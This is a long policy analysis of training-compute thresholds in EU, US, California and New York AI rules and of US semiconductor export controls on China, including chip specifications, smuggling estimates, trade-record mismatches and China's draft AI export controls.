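|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Ended January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export licences for the trained parameters of closed models | Ended May 2025 |
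| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports on new models and incident reports; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 |

### What the thresholds do

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones or have an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category by default. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also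 add models below the threshold based on criteria such as test results and number of users, according to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

Developers of models in this category must assess and reduce risks including loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to cybersecurity, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

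Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press article carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, reported the 10^26 total as a speed in operations per second, which would be a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

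Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The order therefore ended before any model known to exceed its threshold was released. Some developers may still have reported to the government, since the duty also applied to planned training runs.

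The Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule it issued in its last days. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. His objection applies equally to both bills, so the lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the use of a compute threshold.

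### Where the numbers came from

Many secondary accounts say that the thresholds came from Epoch AI's data. That is plausible, but the available primary documents don't show it.

The EU's figure changed late in the negotiations. On 28 November 2023, the country chairing the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise text. *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023) proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a separate test of 10,000 registered business users, but gave no source for either number. Biden's order had used 10^26 four weeks earlier, so the Council may have copied it. The deal negotiators reached on 8 December set the threshold at 10^25.

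Without that tenfold cut, the rule would not have applied to any existing model. GPT-4 had used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, and the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, about 5 × 10^25. Both figures are above 10^25 but below 10^26.

That month, the Commission suggested to journalists that the threshold was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to the TechCrunch report *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The Commission also said that lawmakers had not considered whether the threshold would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, because setting a threshold to capture current frontier models requires some idea of how much compute they used. OpenAI had not published a figure for GPT-4, so negotiators or their advisers probably relied on an outside estimate,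 which could have come from Epoch, press leaks about OpenAI's hardware, or a private briefing.

Some accounts refer to *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), in which the law professor Philipp Hacker wrote that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, citing a study by the nonprofit The Future Society. Hacker wrote the version dated 10 December in response to the finished deal, so it can't show what the negotiators had read. He thought the threshold was too high and wanted 10^24, which would have covered models such as GPT-3.5.

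In their 2025 study of thresholds for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues are no more certain where the figure came from. They write only that it was "likely" set to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, is one of the study's four authors and would have been well placed to know if the number had come from Epoch.

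The American record is less detailed, and the executive order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The AP article says that the people who drafted such rules saw them as an imperfect way to separate the best existing models from a more powerful next generation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the same number as a way to exclude models that testing had shown could not cause critical harm.

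These aims explain why the two figures differ. The EU set its threshold just below the largest models of 2023 so that its rules would cover them, and the United States set its threshold just above those models. Neither choice required precise data. GPT-4 would still have been slightly above 10^25 if Epoch's estimate had been twice the true figure, and Gemini Ultra would still have been below 10^26 if its estimate had been slightly more than half the true figure.

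### What the Commission did with the data later

Epoch's role is much better documented after the deal. The Commission's questions and answers cite Epoch for the claim that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Readers can tell from that figure which companies the rule affects, but the figure played no part in setting the threshold.

The Joint Research Centre study is more significant. After the deal, the centre concluded that the law's rules on general-purpose models needed more technical work, and from September 2024 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts. The pool wrote studies and advised on the Commission's guidelines for developers, which added a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. The study draws on Epoch's data throughout. Its recommendations do not represent the Commission's position.

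Erben and colleagues argue that a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above a fixed level of danger. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because 10^25 covers too many older models that probably don't pose systemic risks.

The study also suggests how regulators could check what developers report. Each developer would report its compute using both the hardware formula and the parameter formula, and regulators would investigate models that performed unusually well for their reported compute. The study treats a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of a breach. That would expose crude misreporting, but not a developer that had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reported half that amount by both methods.

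Public data could also help regulators find unreported training runs. Erben and colleagues propose a map of large computing clusters and their owners, built partly from public reports. More direct checks would need records from cloud companies. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

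The EU's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it. A moving threshold would rise with the frontier, for example by always being one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The table compares the two, and its last row assumes fivefold growth a year after Grok 4.

| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Moving threshold (FLOP) | Fixed threshold as a share of the largest run |
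|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 2.1 × 10^24 | 48% |
| December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra) | 5 × 10^24 | 20% |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^25 | 2% |
| July 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 (projected) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.08% |

When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it covered developers that used at least a fifth as much training compute as the leader. By July 2025, it covered developers that used at least a fiftieth as much.

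*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The number of new models above that threshold is projected to rise every year, which would add to a regulator's workload. By contrast, the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run is projected to stay at about 14 to 16, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

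The second number is stable because of how developers divide up compute. In 2023, the models in the forecast's data used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25, and the other models within a factor of ten of it used about 7 × 10^25. Each of those others used at least 5 × 10^24, so there could be no more than 14 of them. If every training run became five times larger, their combined compute and the minimum for each would both grow fivefold, and the limit would still be 14.

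The forecast depends heavily on judgment. It assumes compute for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. The lower estimate gets three times the weight of the higher one, a choice the paper calls subjective. The forecast also assumes developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

Erben and colleagues' range of 25 to 2,007 models is too wide for planning, since a small office might be able to handle 25 models but 2,007 would overwhelm any existing regulator. The Centre's narrower intervals may only reflect more confidence that past trends will continue. Both forecasts use Epoch's data, so even if they agreed, they wouldn't confirm each other.

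Epoch's projection casts doubt on the plan to raise the threshold to 10^26. It expected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. If the median is right, the higher threshold already catches more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want to cover. To keep pace with four- or fivefold annual growth in training compute, the threshold would have to roughly double at each of their twice-yearly reviews.

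The number of models a law covers could differ from all these forecasts. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them separately. The EU's rules also don't apply to models that nobody offers in Europe.

A moving threshold would keep the workload steady, but it could exempt dangerous models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been well above the moving threshold when it came out in July 2024. A year later, Grok 4 would have raised the threshold above Llama's training compute, exempting Llama even though it was no safer than before.

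A moving threshold also gives companies a reason to manipulate the compute figures they disclose. If a developer announced a training run of 10^28 FLOP, truthfully or not, the threshold would rise to 10^27 FLOP and no longer cover models trained with less compute. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might choose what to disclose in order to influence the threshold. The EU could reduce the problem by using the compute figures that developers must now report to the Commission. Those figures would probably be more accurate than public estimates, but outsiders could no longer check how regulators had set the threshold.

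### Whether compute is a good guide to danger

Some critics object to using training compute at all. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in 2024 that current thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and that the science did not clearly support using compute as a proxy for risk.

Part of the problem is that algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress is worth a 16-fold increase in compute. A developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far below the EU's threshold, so the rule that captured GPT-4 would miss a new model with the same abilities.

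How serious this is depends on the threshold's purpose. If GPT-4's abilities were dangerous in themselves, the threshold should have fallen. If the aim is to study the most advanced models before others catch up, a new model that merely matches GPT-4 doesn't matter much. Training compute at the frontier has also grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year.

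The other part of the objection concerns compute spent after training, when a model reasons at length or makes repeated attempts at a problem. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and a British code of practice, and finds that none bases any duty on the compute a model uses when it runs. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one model might need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference by using more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative, but the general point is hard to dismiss now that most frontier models are reasoning models.

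Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that critics expect too much of thresholds. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and propose using it only as a first filter. Compute is easy to calculate, can be estimated before training starts, and is hard to reduce without making the model less capable. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold, and the results would determine which safeguards each one needs. Direct measures of capability or risk indicate danger better, but they take more work and mostly require a finished model.

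This reply works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 FLOP. Under the executive order, the developer of such a model would have had to file reports and share test results, but could still have built the model. The Future Society's study, as Hacker summarizes it, put the cost of compliance at roughly 1% of development costs even for models of about 10^24 FLOP. In Europe, a developer can also ask the Commission to exempt a harmless model.

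The reply is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because the model may then go unexamined. The EU can still designate such a model, but its officials first need a reason to look at it, which public capability data could provide. If independent tests showed a model performing far above others with similar training compute, the Commission could investigate it even if it fell below the threshold. Trend data on capability may therefore be more useful for correcting a compute threshold than for replacing it.

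Advice on what to count has also changed quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning the large models they knew of usually added about 1% to the compute used, and never more than about 14%. DeepSeek then spent about 20% of R1's compute on training after the main run. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters. It says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

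### Why the EU's figure has not changed

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object.

In July 2025, the Commission was preparing to brief member states on its plans to update the threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

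The EU amended the AI Act that July, mainly to ease its implementation. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it by early December 2026. In the three years since the deal, the largest training runs have probably grown about a hundredfold.

A lack of data doesn't explain the delay. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 23 models above the threshold even without its speculative entries, more than the 10 to 20 that the Commission's outside experts recommended covering.

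The Commission could not decide from the data alone whether to change the threshold. The growing number of models is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. France, Germany and Hacker could all accept Epoch's figures and still disagree, because they want the rule to do different things. The Commission may also have left the threshold alone because it preferred the extra paperwork of a low threshold to the risk that a high one would exempt a model that later causes harm. Companies planning training runs months ahead also benefit from a number that doesn't change.

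The Commission is supposed to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it can easily put off the decision because the law sets no deadline or measured condition that would force one. Publishing better estimates wouldn't change that. A threshold that moved automatically with the estimates would, but it would also give people a reason to manipulate them.

A less drastic solution is to require a regular decision without fixing its outcome in advance. California partly does this. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, though the legislature can ignore the recommendation.

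## Chip and trade records: public data in semiconductor export controls

The United States also uses computing thresholds to decide which chips exporters may send to China. A chip's speed is much easier to establish than a model's training compute, because the maker publishes it and customers can test it. Finding out where the chips end up is harder, and public estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ by a factor of three.

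### How a data sheet decides what needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for any chip that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure that BIS later named total processing performance:

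total processing performance = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so without this factor the score would depend on which speed the maker chose to quote. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. The A100's connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

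| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |
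| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

Even a published specification needs an agreed definition. Nvidia often advertises speeds that its chips reach only when they can skip numbers that are zero, and these are twice the ordinary speeds that the export rules count.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. Both kept the originals' full processing speed for AI work but had slower connections between chips, so neither needed a licence. The slower connections mattered mostly when thousands of chips trained a model together, and Chinese developers could partly work around them.

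In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test. Any data center chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. BIS also set lower limits for chips with a high performance density, meaning total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise buyers could have avoided the rule by combining many small chips.

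The H20 was Nvidia's answer to the new rule. A chip with a score of 2,400 or more would have needed a licence at a density of only 1.6, but the H20's score was 2,368. Between 1,600 and 2,400, the density limit was 3.2. Nvidia made the H20 from the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of it switched off:

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

On a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have broken the density limit.

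The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory is about a fifth faster. When a model generates an answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H20 can read about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The weaker chip could therefore produce text faster for a single user. BIS's measure was accurate, but it left out memory speed, which became more important as reasoning models began to generate much longer answers.

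### From the H20 to rented computing power

The Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring licences for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or connection speed. It reversed course in July. The next month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then, China was itself restricting H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

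Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. In January 2026, BIS began considering licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both, and the policy left Blackwell chips that powerful under a presumption of refusal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the company was restarting H200 production for China, according to a photo caption in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

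Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, or in Macau. Compute for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

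The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there unusually likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip.

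These rules require different evidence from the first ones. An exporter could read a data sheet and work out whether the 2022 limit applied. To comply with the new rule, exporters and data centers must investigate who owns their customers, which data sheets and satellite images don't show.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of a country's compute stock usually start with chip sales. Analysts take a chipmaker's reported revenue, estimate how much came from each product, and divide by that product's price. For example, Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Since an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, that is about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. If the average price had been $10,000, the same revenue would imply 1.8 million chips.

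Company accounts then help assign the chips to owners. A cloud company's spending on equipment limits how many chips it can have bought, and some companies also disclose individual purchases. This works less well for private companies and for buyers that use intermediaries to hide their purchases.

Customs records show the value of the computers and components that cross each border. They cover companies that publish no accounts, but the categories are broad, so analysts have to estimate what share of a shipment consisted of AI chips. They must also avoid counting a chip twice if it enters one country as a component and another inside a finished server.

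Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how many chips an individual data center could run. They estimate its power supply from its cooling equipment and electrical substations, then divide by the power each chip needs. If an H100 and its share of the supporting equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site could run roughly 70,000 of them. But the images don't show which chips are inside or whether the owner has installed as many as the power supply allows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

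Epoch's own projects give three figures for China's share of AI compute.

| Method | China's share | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer dataset, 2025 | About 15% | Known large systems in China | Most of the world's chips, including all small clusters |
| Import records since 2022 | About 10% | Chips that China imported or made itself | Undeclared or misdescribed shipments; chips from before 2022 |
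| Chip ownership | Just over 5% | Chips attributed to Chinese owners | Chips whose owner is unknown or hidden |

The first figure comes from the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so uneven coverage could easily explain why it is the highest. Smuggling may account for much of the difference between the other two. Epoch's smuggling report implies that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. That is about 6%, close to the ownership figure. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises China's share to about 9%, close to the import figure.

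Epoch's 90% interval for chip smuggling into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's share would be about 7% at the low end and about 14% at the high end. Better sales data would do little to settle how much compute China has, because much of the uncertainty comes from chips that nobody recorded as going there.

None of the three figures includes compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners abroad. That omission could matter as much as smuggling when judging what a Chinese developer can train. But a treaty limiting the chips on each country's territory would count rented chips towards the country that hosts them.

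### What mismatched trade records can prove

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two customs agencies' figures for the same trade rarely match exactly, partly because import values usually include freight and insurance and a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January. Such differences are far too small to explain a sixfold gap.

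A more serious alternative is that the agencies define the trading partner differently. China generally records where imported goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sent ordinary servers to Hong Kong and a distributor there sold them to China, nobody would have broken the law, but Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong and China could record an import from Malaysia.

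Smuggling is still a plausible explanation because only the exporter has a strong reason to lie. Selling controlled American chips is legal within China, as Epoch notes, so the importer can declare them, but the exporter has to hide the destination from American and Malaysian officials. That would explain why the Chinese figures are high and the Malaysian ones are low.

Trade totals can't show which chips were in the servers or who shipped them. If the whole $3.2 billion difference was spent on AI servers at the prices in two of the smuggling cases Epoch lists, it would have bought between 130,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is up to about a quarter of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling, but adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

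A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware credits the compute researcher Lennart Heim with noticing the figures and asks whether Malaysia was building its own data centers or passing chips on to China. Buyers may also have been stockpiling ahead of the Diffusion Framework's chip limits, which never took effect.

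Records of individual companies can link shipments to a buyer. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of chip diversion in six months of government records. It thinks the true volume was almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that press reports describe as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

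That hardware contained at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch used. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody saw

Epoch's central estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

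The first starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, totalling about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees of the American server maker Supermicro, make up 89% of this total. Prosecutors accused the employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of these servers reached China, and suggests that most of the $2.5 billion did. Epoch assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion did.

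It then adjusted for false or overstated allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. If 80% of the alleged total was real and a quarter of all smuggling was detected, the answer would be:

282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100-equivalents

A detection rate of 80% lowers the estimate to 282,000, and a rate of 10% raises it to almost 2.3 million. Epoch's median under this approach is lower, about 530,000, because Epoch also discounts uncertain cases such as Megaspeed individually.

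The detection rate is largely an informed guess. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that detection should be easier for chips than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The report's uncertainty range for the rate is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 the ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller, which gives a total between about 8,000 and 1.8 million chips. Epoch then added chips that buyers obtained without going through the market. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

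The two medians are close, but the calculations aren't independent, because they share several cases and both use press reports. Epoch combined the results by averaging random draws from each, and acknowledges that this narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bound of either calculation (180,000 and 230,000), so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

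Other estimates roughly agree with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, against Epoch's 169,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch took much of its market calculation from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, so a mistake in the CNAS model could affect all three estimates.

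The evidence is strong enough to conclude that smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of chips, but not to determine whether enforcement is working. If the low end of Epoch's range is correct, investigators have already found most of the smuggling, but if the high end is correct, they have missed most of it and China has obtained more compute from smugglers than from legal sources.

### The same data on both sides

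*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes two camps in Washington. One, which includes Anthropic, wants tighter controls while the United States has a large lead in compute. It expects AI systems that build their own successors to give the leader a decisive advantage, and argues that the United States could safely slow its own development only if China did too. The other camp, which includes Huang, expects more gradual AI progress and argues that controls push China to make its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones.

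Both sides accept that the United States has far more compute than China. It has received about seven times as much since 2022, according to Epoch's import data. One side sees this lead as an advantage that controls protect, while the other sees it as evidence that the United States could tolerate some sales.

Epoch's forecast for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is just as open to interpretation. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. Supporters of export controls can point out that the restrictions on memory are holding Huawei back. But Huawei's production could still grow while falling relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times larger after two years, and Huawei could drop from 4% to 1% of it while producing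 over 50% more compute. Opponents can attribute that growth to the controls.

This forecast cannot settle the argument for either side, because the argument depends on how much Huawei would have produced without controls. China restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed them again, which suggests that the Chinese government wants self-reliance even when American chips are available. Opponents of the controls could reply that earlier controls had already convinced it not to depend on American suppliers.

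Rhodium modelled the gap between compute installed in the United States and compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It compared two policies, one of selling China access through American cloud companies and one of strict enforcement with no H200 sales.

| Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030 if the US sells access | Gap in 2030 with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
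| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

If the policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese production grows, enforcement leaves the larger gap in both rows. If opponents are right that enforcement is what makes production grow quickly, the comparison is between selling access with slow growth and enforcement with fast growth, and both give a fivefold gap. Even then, on Rhodium's figures, enforcement wouldn't reduce the American lead by 2030. But it would leave China with a much stronger chip industry after 2030, a period Rhodium's scenarios don't cover.

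Enforcement also has a larger effect early on. Rhodium estimates that it would double the gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. That figure will matter most to people who expect the decisive period in AI to come within two years, while those who expect slow progress will care more about what China can make in the 2030s. Better compute data can't resolve this disagreement, which is about what compute will be able to do and when.

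### Whether officials used the public estimates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clearly used data that companies publish. Its export-control limit of 4,800 falls just below the A100's 4,992, and BIS almost certainly chose it with that chip in mind. But a data sheet is a product specification, not AI trend data. BIS explained the 2022 and 2023 rules as a response to China's use of advanced chips for military purposes, a rationale that doesn't require an estimate of national compute stocks.

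There is less evidence that officials relied on outside estimates of where chips went. The summary of the November 2026 rule lists five countries as presenting a higher risk of diversion but gives no source. Epoch had published the Malaysian trade mismatch two months earlier, which might have influenced the decision to include Malaysia. But suspicion of diversion through Malaysia was much older. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country.

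Officials have information that outside researchers don't. They can question exporters, read licence applications and use intelligence reports. Huang long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, directly contradicted this. In June 2025 Kessler also told Congress that, by the department's own assessment, Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

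Much of the information came to the public from the government. Half of the alleged diversions in Epoch's list, measured in H100-equivalents, come from the Supermicro indictment. BIS had stopped some of the company's shipments long before prosecutors announced their accusations. If officials later cited Epoch's smuggling estimate, they would partly be citing their own investigation.

Outside researchers don't know how good the government's figures are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate, and offers a public one in case it doesn't. Public estimates also help people without security clearances, including most journalists and foreign officials, who would otherwise have to take the government's word.

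The Megaspeed case shows that having evidence doesn't guarantee action. Journalists had documented the company's imports and the apparently missing chips. According to Rhodium, reports later emerged that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department had also spent months delaying a decision to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for action. It added the company on 23 November 2026, after leaks had turned the case into a scandal. The publicity may have made the delay harder to sustain, but a shortage of data was not the main obstacle.

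The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Tracing the effect of public data on the rule would therefore require those bodies' records as well as the Commerce Department's, and the National Security Council's are especially hard to obtain.

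### China's draft controls and public rankings

China has proposed controls that would refer to public capability data directly. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the draft's annex, under which exporters would need a licence for a large model that met any one of three conditions:

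- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability has reached a "globally leading level"

A note in the annex defines the last condition as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The draft therefore depends on public rankings, though a model could be restricted for its size or training compute without appearing in them.

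The draft would also restrict agent systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips would need a licence too, as would the design of AI chips made with a 14-nanometre or finer process. China would ban exports of models that are trained on what it calls "core data" and offered as a service. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that models trained on "important data" would be restricted whatever their size.

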